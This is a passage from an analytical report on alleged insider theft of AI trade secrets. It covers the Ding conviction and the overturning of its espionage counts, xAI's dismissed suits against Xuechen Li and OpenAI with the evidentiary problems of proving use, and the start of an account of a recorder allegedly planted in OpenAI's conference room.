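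The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, they convicted him on all fourteen counts. That is a short time to assess 105 technical documents, although the jurors had already sat through an 11-day trial. They could convict on every count without accepting all 105 documents, but they had to find at least one stolen trade secret in each of the seven categories. They must therefore have accepted that Google took reasonable measures to protect at least one document in each category.

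The trial also did not fully test Google's security. The defence wanted to call James Pooley, a lawyer who specialises in trade secrets. Chhabria let him speak about best practices and the trade-offs companies face in designing their protections, but not give an opinion on Google's own practices or on what Google did after it was alerted to the copying, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025). The jurors therefore had to apply the general standards to Google themselves, relying mainly on the company's security staff to explain its systems.

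On 29 June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or give him a new trial, which settled the question of theft in the trial court. Two weeks earlier, he had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Because the law required only that Google's controls be reasonable and that the jury have enough evidence to find them so, the 29 June ruling was not a finding that the controls were good.

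### Could someone rebuild Google's system from the documents?

Steve Novak, a chip engineer who testified for the defence, told the jury it was "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to reproduce Google's system, or even part of it. In her opening statement, defence lawyer Lora Krsulich had compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle. She argued that the value comes from the billions of dollars Google has put into its data centres.

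Some of the evidence supports the comparison. In 2022 a company that interviewed Ding told his recruiter that Google's infrastructure was mostly built in-house and highly integrated, so its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. A start-up with three employees and no chip factory probably has little use for details of a TPU's parts.

The government's expert called the technology extremely valuable to competitors. In closing arguments, prosecutor Molly Priedeman told jurors that the government's experts had said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

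The two experts were partly answering different questions, since a competitor can skip much of a design process without being able to copy the finished system. Novak partly conceded this. *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (Miller, 2026) reports that he said some of the information would be valuable to competitors. *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) gives a more dismissive version, in which the documents had "minimal value". Either version was a problem for the defence, because the legal test requires only some economic value, not a complete blueprint.

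Novak's evidence is more useful for judging how much harm Ding could have done. It suggests that a rival would have needed people, money and chips as well as the files, and that a large company with its own chip designers would have gained far more from the files than Ding's start-up could have.

### Did Ding use the files or pass them on?

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or that he opened the notes after uploading them to his personal account. Fondo told the jury that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. According to defence arguments summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Chhabria later found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going.

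However, Ding moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned and around the time he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, which suggests he was still interested in them. He may also have passed on some of Google's knowledge in other ways. Prosecutors alleged that his demonstration video for MiraclePlus was about Google's technology. Yuan had also asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's intranet. Ding answered that it would be better to talk about it when he got back, and it is unclear from the trial reports whether he ever did.

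None of this was necessary for a conviction, because theft of trade secrets is complete when someone takes a secret with the required intent, even if they never use it. Fondo's argument was really about that intent. If Ding did nothing with the files for months, perhaps he never meant to do anything with them. In the June order, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" against that view.

### Why the evidence of espionage came too late

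To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show what Ding intended or knew when he stole the trade secrets, so Chhabria's reasoning depends on the order of events.

| Date | Ding's conduct | Connection with the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploads the secrets in the charges to a personal account | None shown; he deals with a private start-up and private investors |
| October 2023 | Incorporates Zhisuan | Begins a tour to meet possible partners |
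| Early November 2023 | Meets Lingang Group in Shanghai, then officials in Chongqing | Lingang is state-owned; the Chongqing officials run a government-sponsored industrial zone |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitches Zhisuan in Beijing | Lists a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank as prospective customers |
| Around early December 2023 | Applies to a talent programme in Shanghai | A city district oversees the programme |
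| December 2023 | Downloads the secrets to his own computer | The contacts above are now under way |

After the first meeting, Ding wrote that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus's founder, Lu Qi, and provide computing power if Lu took part. In Sichuan, Zhisuan signed an agreement with a research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology to apply together for government research projects. In his application for the talent programme, Ding wrote that he planned to help China develop "world class compute infrastructure capability". If he had stolen the files in December 2023, a jury could reasonably have concluded from these contacts that he expected state bodies to benefit.

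The theft that prosecutors presented to the jury ended in April. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said he found it "very hard" to conclude that Ding had the necessary intent "in April based on what he did in September or October", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Ding's later conduct may have revealed an earlier plan, but an equally good explanation was that he took the files to advance his own career, failed to raise money from private investors, and then looked for state partners because he needed customers and cash.

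The commercial evidence had no such gap. Ding was talking to Rongshu when he made the first uploads in May 2022, and he and Yuan were looking for investors in the spring of 2023. Zhisuan did not exist as a company until October 2023, so it is hard to argue that he copied files for its benefit in May 2022. This hardly matters for the theft conviction, because an intent to benefit himself was enough.

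On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He called the case "the rare criminal trial where the government managed to obtain a conviction" without sufficient evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). A judge may overrule a jury this way only if no reasonable juror could have found that element proved beyond reasonable doubt.

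Ding's incompetence helped his defence against the espionage charges. Chhabria described the conduct shown at trial as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Lawyers Christine Adams and Tony Brown (2026) similarly write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A clumsy thief can still mean to help a government, but his clumsiness makes it harder to show that he was following a long-term plan. Prosecutors needed the jury to believe that Ding was already working towards Chinese state partnerships in 2022 or early 2023. He drifted from recruiter to recruiter, left his first start-up within a year and invented a reference from a vice-president, which does not look like the behaviour of someone carrying out a two-year plan.

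### The government's answer

Boome argued for the prosecution at the June hearing that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan to work with Chinese state bodies "even as far back as May 2022". At the previous hearing, in May, he had told Judge Chhabria it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could infer from Ding's boasts in November what he had been thinking months before. Chhabria replied that the inference was "too great a leap", Courthouse News reports.

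I can see why prosecutors thought a jury could infer Ding's intent from his later conduct. Intent usually has to be inferred, and jurors often infer it from what a defendant did next. But prosecutors had to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Ding may have had state customers in mind all along, but prosecutors had no message, payment or meeting from the period of the uploads to show that this was more than a possibility.

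Prosecutors also tried to place the theft at a time when the evidence of intent was strong, by arguing that Ding's downloads in December 2023 were theft too. In May, prosecutor Roland Chang described the uploads and downloads as "two separate instances of the same crime". By June, Priedeman was calling them "different means of committing the same crime" in a continuing course of conduct.

Chhabria had two objections. The first was that in December Ding was only copying files he already had, whereas each upload in 2022 and 2023 could count as a theft because each contained different information. The judge said he did not see how moving "the stuff he already stole" from one place to another could be theft. This objection is the more debatable of the two, since both criminal sections list downloading among the forbidden acts and Ding had no permission to put the files on his own computer. But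 if every new copy were a new theft, a thief who backed up a laptop holding stolen files once a week would commit a new crime each time.

Chhabria's second objection was that prosecutors had never put this theory to the jury. They had mentioned the downloads at trial but, as he saw it, had argued that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023. Fondo told him prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences". That seems right, and it makes the ruling narrower than it may appear. Chhabria did not hold that an engineer is safe from an espionage charge if the foreign government appears only after the files have been copied. If Ding had sent the secrets to Lingang in November, that would presumably have been a new offence with clear intent. And if prosecutors had built their case around the December downloads, Chhabria would have had to rule on them directly.

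The ruling makes espionage hard to prove against someone who collects files first and looks for a buyer later, as many insiders probably do. But every AI engineer knows that the Chinese government wants a strong AI industry. If that knowledge were enough, almost any theft to help a Chinese start-up would become economic espionage, and the separate requirement of a benefit to the government would mean very little.

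### The sentence

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

The sentence was light compared with the maximum of ten years for each theft count, but severe compared with the three months of home confinement and no restitution that Ding's lawyers had requested. They argued that the proper range was zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause any. Federal sentences for theft depend heavily on the size of the actual or intended loss, so the dispute over what the documents were worth came up again at sentencing. Chhabria's finding that Ding never built anything with them helped the defence at this stage, though it had not prevented a conviction.

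It may also matter that the sentence is one day short of a year. Ding is a Chinese national who could lose his US residence permit because of the conviction. Under US immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation much harder to fight. Reports of the sentencing do not say whether this was why Chhabria chose that length.

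Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was fined $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Miller's figure is probably right, since Miller had covered the trial and wrote within hours of the hearing, but only the court's written judgment could confirm the amount.

### Appeals and sanctions

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His grounds are not yet public, but obvious possibilities are the 160,000 people with access and the limits on Pooley's testimony.

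It is not clear whether the government has also appealed to restore the seven espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that it had the right to. Prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal, but the jury had already convicted Ding, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. In August the Justice Department had not said what it would do, and press coverage since then has not reported an appeal. For now, only the seven theft convictions stand.

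On 19 October 2026, the US State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them: Ding's company Zhisuan, the management company of the incubator MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds set up in 2020 and 2022, and a partnership that the first fund owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. Rongshu, which hired Ding while he was making the first uploads, is not on the list.

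The legal basis for the sanctions is U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which authorises sanctions on foreign persons for significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department says it must also sanction those who benefit from such a theft. The department does not have to prove anything to a jury or show that a foreign government was involved, so Ding's acquittal did not prevent the sanctions. The China Money Network report still describes him as convicted of economic espionage, two months after Chhabria set those convictions aside.

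MiraclePlus is a surprising target. It agreed in November 2023 to take a 7 percent stake in Zhisuan, but prosecutors at Ding's trial portrayed it as one of the parties he deceived. They said he gave it a false reference, and its published biography of him described the platform he had "previously built at Google", as though he had already left. The State Department may have evidence about MiraclePlus that never came up at the trial, but on the trial evidence alone, it is hard to see what the incubator gained from the theft, since Ding never made a product out of the files.

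## What was taken from xAI, and was OpenAI responsible?

xAI says that Xuechen Li copied confidential files, including Grok's source code, from his work laptop three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. It found the copying in its own security logs after 17 days. Google took 587 days in Ding's case and needed an outside tip. No court has decided whether Li stole trade secrets. A judge has twice dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, the second time for good, because xAI's allegations were too thin to suggest that OpenAI had asked for the files, knowingly received them or used them. She was judging what xAI had alleged and did not find that nothing reached OpenAI. xAI is appealing.

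### Li's last days at xAI

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed against him on 28 August, he helped develop and train Grok and worked on parts of every layer of the company's technology. Limiting employees to the files they needed would therefore have kept very little from him.

In the summer of 2025 xAI arranged for Li to sell some of his shares. He received $4.7 million on 23 July and another $2.2 million on 25 July. xAI says it agreed to the second sale because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. On the day of the second payment, he allegedly copied files from his xAI laptop to personal storage. He resigned on 28 July.

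xAI presents the share sales as part of a betrayal, but they are better evidence that Li planned to leave than that he planned to steal. Anyone about to quit a private company has a good reason to turn shares into cash first.

The complaint contains very little about the files. xAI vaguely calls them "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT" and says they could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. The accusation soon became more specific. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reports that Li was accused of taking the "entire code base". In its later suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that he uploaded source code to a personal cloud account and then downloaded it to his own laptop. xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets, but does not allege in its complaint against Li that he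 took any.

A company has good reason to be vague in a public complaint, since describing a secret in detail would reveal it. But without a list of files, nobody outside the case can judge the claim about billions of dollars.

xAI also alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them and deleted his browser history and system logs. People compress large uploads for ordinary reasons, although renaming and compressing can also hide files from software that looks for particular names or contents. Deleting the logs is much harder to explain innocently. It didn't work, presumably because the security software kept its own records somewhere Li could not reach.

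On 11 August xAI found the upload and emailed Li to demand the data. He hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August. xAI says that at those meetings he admitted, aloud and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files on purpose and tried to hide it.

This admission is the strongest evidence against Li, but xAI describes it in one paragraph as admitting that he misappropriated "trade secrets" and in another as admitting that he took files and covered his tracks. The second description seems closer to what an engineer would write with a defence lawyer present. If that version is accurate, xAI would still have to prove that the files met the legal definition of a trade secret.

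On 18 August Li signed an agreement that let forensic experts copy his devices and accounts. xAI says he did not provide the password for the most important account, and that he had changed it a week earlier, after receiving the demand letter. xAI also found accounts he had not mentioned. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. When xAI sued on 28 August, it knew that files had gone into the account but, without the password, could not see whether they had gone anywhere else.

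### The protections xAI says it had

| Protection | What happened, on xAI's account |
|---|---|
| Access only for job duties | Li's duties covered the whole of xAI's technology |
| Security training and background checks | Li copied the files anyway |
| Encrypted, regularly updated laptops | Li was the authorised user, so neither measure stood in his way |
| Software to detect and prevent exfiltration | It logged the upload but did not stop it, and xAI found the entry 17 days later |
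| A contract letting xAI check personal devices for its files | xAI first asked for access on 11 August |
| A certificate, signed on leaving, that he had returned everything | Li signed it on 1 August with the files still in his account |

xAI also points to its written security policy, its security team and two outside standards. It uses NIST 800-171, a set of US government requirements for protecting sensitive information, as its baseline, and it has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These would help to show reasonable measures in court, but they say little about whether xAI could stop a trusted engineer with access to everything.

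xAI added in an amended complaint against OpenAI that October that it limited permissions for sending data outside the company, according to Beck Reed Riden. If those limits applied to Li's laptop, they did not stop an upload of source code. xAI may have exempted its engineers because they needed to move code, but it has not explained this.

xAI's log review found the copying without outside help, which nothing in the Ding case did before December 2023. Li gave notice on 28 July and stayed until 1 August. If his resignation had prompted a check of his recent transfers, xAI could have confronted him before he left. xAI called the review "routine", so his departure does not seem to have prompted it.

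Like Ding's self-deletion affidavit, Li's exit certificate relied on his word. xAI had bargained for a right to check, but says it let him go without further investigation because he signed the certificate. It had a legal reason to stress how much it trusted him, since its fraud claim requires it to show that it relied on his false statements. Its trade-secret claim also requires it to show that it was careful, so xAI had to make the compatible but awkward arguments that it was vigilant and that it was easily deceived.

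OpenAI disputes that xAI was careful. In its answer to the later suit, OpenAI (2025) says xAI had staff use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and sometimes kept sending company information to people who had left. If true, this would help a defendant argue that xAI's protections were not reasonable. Neither dismissal was based on that question.

### The restraining order and the criminal inquiry

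FBI agents searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person the day before xAI sued him. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, and told Li he was the subject of a criminal investigation. These details come from his own court filings, which the lawyer Sarah Tishler summarises in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

The criminal inquiry has shaped Li's response. At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order, but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits. Li has not publicly given his own version of events.

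Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order that day. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for a forensic search and to list every place where he had stored xAI's information. It also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with people who worked there, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information.

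Lin could keep Li out of a job because she had evidence that he had copied files, not just that he knew secrets, and she tied the ban to the deletion of those files. Still, the ban gave xAI a lot of control over when he could work again, especially as the FBI had some of the devices. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court extended it.

A week later Lin ruled that Li had to answer xAI's questions but could invoke the Fifth Amendment on particular ones. She also let xAI start seeking records from third parties. By the following spring, Li had refused to say whether he had shared any xAI trade secrets with OpenAI. A court may hold such a refusal against him in a civil case, though a jury may not in a criminal trial.

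Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction for 2 December 2025. The hearing's outcome and the suit's progress towards trial are unclear. There is no public sign that prosecutors have charged Li.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025. The two companies were already enemies: Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, and has sued it repeatedly. OpenAI called the case "yet another front in Mr. Musk’s ongoing campaign of harassment", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

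xAI alleged that OpenAI had recruited its staff in order to get its secrets. Eight engineers and executives left for OpenAI at around the same time. Two of them, Li and an engineer called Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code while they were negotiating with OpenAI, and both were talking to the same recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The pattern could mean that the recruiter wanted the code. It could also mean that one recruiter was handling several candidates from the same company, and that some engineers copy their work when they are about to leave.

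The accusation about Li depended heavily on dates. On 24 July the recruiter told him she was sending a link, which xAI believed led to cloud storage, and he uploaded the code the next day. OpenAI replied that the link led to a folder of pay and benefits documents, where Li could not upload or download anything, and included the recruiter's emails in its court filing. OpenAI's explanation of the link is convincing. xAI itself alleged that the code went to Li's personal account, not to the folder, and Lin's final ruling does not mention the link.

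The companies also disagree about when Li accepted the job at OpenAI. xAI says he had accepted it before he resigned on 28 July. OpenAI says it made the offer that day and Li accepted by 1 August. If OpenAI's dates are right, he copied the code before he had a formal offer, though he may well have expected one.

xAI alleged that Fraiture used AirDrop, Apple's short-range file transfer, to send source code to his personal device. It also alleged that he deleted the code before he started at OpenAI, during his garden leave, the paid period before his employment at xAI ended. He could have kept another copy, but xAI did not allege that.

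The third main figure was a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. At first xAI alleged only that he knew its confidential plans and had struck a "corrupt bargain" with OpenAI. OpenAI replied that he had left because he refused to tolerate illegal activity at xAI, an accusation he had made in an arbitration claim, and that he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks later. In October xAI added that he had taken its data-centre expansion plan to OpenAI, where he went on to manage GPU purchases, according to Beck Reed Riden. Even without any files, someone in that job who remembered what a supplier charged xAI could negotiate better for OpenAI.

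OpenAI says it tells new employees that it does not want other companies' secrets and makes them agree not to bring any, but this too relies on their honesty. OpenAI also says that before the suit its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI what had been taken, so they could check whether OpenAI had it, and got no reply. xAI may not have wanted to describe its secrets to a rival, but it could perhaps have offered hashes (short codes computed from each file). OpenAI could then have searched for exact copies without learning what the files contained.

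### The first dismissal and the limits of a new employer's liability

Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit on 24 February 2026, before either side had to hand over evidence. To avoid dismissal, xAI's allegations had to make wrongdoing by OpenAI plausible, not just possible. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

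xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired or used any of its code. A company can also be liable for inducing someone else to take a secret. Lin accepted for the purposes of the ruling that Li and Fraiture had copied source code, but found "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", according to Daily Journal's *xAI’s lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

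Finally, an employer may be liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. Li never worked for OpenAI, which withdrew his job offer, and xAI itself said that Fraiture had deleted his copy before he started there.

The allegations about the other six employees were weaker. According to *OpenAI defeats xAI's trade secrets lawsuit*, a news report on the ruling, two had kept work chats on their devices, one had refused to sign certificates about confidential information, one had tried and failed to open xAI's files after joining OpenAI, and two had only changed jobs. The failed attempt is the most troubling because it happened while the person worked at OpenAI, but the person acquired no secrets through it.

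Tishler argues that xAI's success against Li hurt its case against OpenAI. The restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, so he could not have used the code there. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Li was due to start on 19 August, two weeks before Lin issued the order, so something else had already delayed him.

Courts are reluctant to infer theft from hiring because almost every experienced engineer knows a former employer's secrets. Some US states accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a company sue on the grounds that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court reasoned that it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which state law does not allow. OpenAI pointed out that xAI had benefited from this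 freedom to change employers, since its founders included people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

The rule protects employees, but it also protects an employer that avoids asking questions. A company could hire eight people from a rival, have each of them sign a promise not to use the rival's secrets, and still benefit from whatever they remembered. The rival would have trouble proving anything unless someone had left a message showing what happened.

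However, hiring an employee does not protect a company that has another company's data. In April 2026, a federal judge in California barred one AI data-labelling company from using or destroying information it had allegedly obtained from another while interviewing and hiring one of the other's employees, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple now accuses OpenAI itself of "misappropriation at the organizational level".

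### The second dismissal and Li's interview

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI instead asked her to pause the case for six months so it could gather evidence through other litigation. She refused on 9 March, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's new complaint, filed later that month, centred on a presentation that Li allegedly gave to OpenAI engineers as part of his job interviews. xAI said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers, and had pursued Li because he had done this work on Grok 4. It had also found a slide deck with "confidential material" on the first page. The slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, the problems it had run into and which methods had worked best.

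OpenAI had told the court the previous October that the presentation never happened. Its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) said the evidence would show this "unequivocally". The existence of a deck does not prove OpenAI wrong, because Li could have prepared slides and not used them. xAI did not allege that he had shown them to anyone. The case never reached the exchange of evidence, so no court has decided whether the presentation took place.

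Lin assumed that Li did give the presentation but still dismissed the suit on 15 June. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she wrote that employers routinely ask candidates to describe past work, and that any employer that did so could face a lawsuit if that counted as inducing candidates to reveal secrets. xAI had alleged that OpenAI asked Li about "technical aspects" of a project, but not that it asked for xAI's proprietary methods.

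xAI also argued that OpenAI must have realised during the presentation that it was hearing trade secrets. Lin thought the label on the first slide did not show this. The engineers would have had to see the label or hear Li read it out. They would have had to understand it as referring to xAI's information, although Li also had a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI about his recruitment. And they would have had to recognise that the contents were trade secrets and not merely sensitive. At each step there was an obvious innocent explanation that xAI had not ruled out. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which the biotechnology company Genentech alleged that a rival had received a report marked with Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only", along with an instruction not to show it to others.

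Lin's doubts about the label are reasonable, but her third step is easier to question. Specialists in reinforcement learning would probably know roughly which details of a rival's newest model were public. But Lin could not tell how detailed the slides were, because xAI had not filed them. Companies often ask to file secret documents under seal, which lets the judge read them without making them public. xAI may not have done this because it feared any further disclosure, or because the slides were less revealing than its description of them.

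Li's refusal to answer questions did not help xAI either, because even if Lin had inferred from it that Li shared secrets, that would not have shown what OpenAI's engineers understood. Similarly, a criminal conviction could establish that Li stole the files, but not that OpenAI knew.

Lin also held that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. She wrote that acquiring a secret under the federal statute requires some active conduct, and that sitting through Li's presentation was only "passive receipt". This rule makes sense for a company that opens an unexpected email from a rival's employee, but it is more debatable for one that schedules a technical presentation, realises it is hearing stolen secrets and lets the speaker continue. On Lin's reading, that company would not be liable until it used or disclosed the secrets.

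xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which reported the notice on 13 July. There is no report yet of a decision. The appeals court will judge for itself whether the complaint was good enough, and the holding on passive receipt looks like an obvious target. But xAI would also have to overturn Lin's finding about what OpenAI knew. If it won on both, it would get the chance to demand evidence from OpenAI, not damages.

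OpenAI argued in its answer that xAI sued in bad faith, and it may try to recover its legal costs on that ground. Courts rarely grant such requests. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed an award of this kind because there was no evidence of an improper motive, even though the claim had no merit. OpenAI can cite Musk's history of lawsuits as evidence of motive, but xAI says an engineer admitted in writing that he took its files.

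### How could anyone prove use?

If xAI's suit had survived, xAI would have had to prove its case, and it is hard to prove that a rival used stolen code in an AI model because customers see the model's answers but not the code used to train it. In Beck Reed Riden's analysis, Tishler calls this the black box problem and notes that even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not fully understand how their models work.

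Her argument confuses not knowing why a model gave a certain answer with not knowing which programs were used to train it. An AI company may be unable to explain the answer, but it can usually identify the programs, because it keeps them along with records of when they ran. The company can therefore check whether stolen code was used much more easily than outsiders, who would find it hard to detect.

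Outsiders can sometimes find good clues that code was stolen. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), former executives of a self-driving car company started a competitor, which demonstrated advanced self-driving only ten weeks after one of them had left. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently so fast. The competitor also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, and the expert testified that the stolen code would work only with the radar there. The judge granted an injunction before anyone had compared the two companies' code. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the rival's design software had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

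xAI would struggle to make either argument. AI companies release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement is not suspicious by itself. OpenAI was also no start-up with ten weeks of experience. xAI's own complaint against Li names o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI already had. If a later version of ChatGPT got better at reasoning, continued work on o3's methods would be an obvious explanation.

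With access to OpenAI's systems, xAI could look for three kinds of evidence.

**Code comparison** would be the most direct test. An independent expert could compare the companies' source code without showing either company the other's. Both probably use many of the same publicly available programs, which the expert would first have to exclude. The expert would then look for matches in the remaining code, especially ones with no practical purpose, such as the same spelling mistake in a comment or the same needless step in a calculation. A few of these would be strong evidence of copying. Finding none would be weaker evidence of innocence, because an engineer or an AI coding tool can rewrite a program so that it works the same way but looks different.

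Access logs could show whether the files reached OpenAI. Cloud storage companies typically record when someone accesses an account and from which internet address. OpenAI's own network logs might show a connection to Li's account or a transfer from one of his devices. For Li, the important period runs from the upload on 25 July 2025 to the FBI search on 27 August. Logs can show that OpenAI had an opportunity to use the code, but not that it did. Complete logs with no sign of a transfer would be good evidence in OpenAI's favour.

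xAI had permission from September 2025 to seek records from third parties in its case against Li. Its complaint the following March still described no transfer of the code to OpenAI, which suggests that it had not found one. It was also asking for more time to gather evidence that month, though, so it may not yet have had the logs that mattered.

**Training records** would matter more for claims about methods than for claims about code. Engineers normally record the settings and results of each experiment. If OpenAI had developed a training recipe independently, its records should show false starts and gradual improvement. If the recipe had first appeared in complete form in the weeks after Li's interview, the jury would want to know where it came from. The source might be innocent, such as a newly published paper, so xAI would also need the engineers' messages and interview notes from those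 weeks.

All these records belong to the defendant or to third parties. xAI's lawyers told Lin that they could not be expected to have evidence of OpenAI's conduct until the court let them demand it. Their complaint is fair, but the barrier exists for a good reason. If suspicion were enough to demand evidence, any AI company could sue a competitor that had hired its engineers and have experts search the competitor's code. Tishler advises companies to look for outside clues before they sue, and to send the other side an early demand to preserve its records.

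Even complete access to OpenAI's code and records might not show whether OpenAI used what Li allegedly presented. Several of his slides were about training problems and which methods worked best. Suppose an OpenAI engineer learned from them that a method was a waste of time and never tried it. OpenAI could have saved months of work and millions of dollars in computing without leaving any code to compare or any experiment in its records.

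## What other insider thefts have been alleged at AI companies?

Several other insiders face accusations, but few of the cases involve technology for training models. Federal prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in September 2026. Apple and OpenAI accuse each other of benefiting from stolen hardware plans. In a third case, prosecutors charged three engineers over phone-chip secrets and allege that one of them viewed some of the secrets in Iran.

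Ding and Li uploaded files to personal cloud accounts. The channels in these cases are more varied:

| Accused | Allegedly taken | Channel | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI engineer | Executives' conversations | Hidden recorder | Security sweep about two days later |
| Former OpenAI employee, now at Apple | More than 100 files on an unreleased device | Personal accounts | Internal review, at most 134 days later |
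| Samaneh Ghandali, Google engineer, and two others | Phone-processor designs | Messaging channels and photographs of screens | Google's security systems |
| Valeo engineer who joined Nvidia | Source code for parking software | Copies on a personal computer | He shared his screen on a video call |

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who came to the United States in 2011 to study computer science at MIT. He worked at Meta for five years and founded a start-up before joining OpenAI in July 2025, according to *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026). In 2025 he also became a partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm. He was an engineer on OpenAI's product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

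His job let him into the building but gave him no authority to enter the conference room or attend meetings there. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with governments. Restricting access to files does little to protect this kind of information, because executives may discuss a decision weeks before anyone writes it down and data loss prevention software cannot detect a microphone.

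The recorder was a circuit board and microphone about the size of a thumb. Prosecutors say Alfozan wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the room's television on or about 28 September. The port presumably supplied power. OpenAI found that the recorder's contents were encrypted.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan spent more than a month planning this with ChatGPT and one of OpenAI's internal AI agents. He allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder that would encrypt its recordings and let him listen live through a browser, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. At work, he allegedly asked a productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Anyone booking a meeting might ask the same questions, so they would have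 given a security team little reason for suspicion before it found the recorder.

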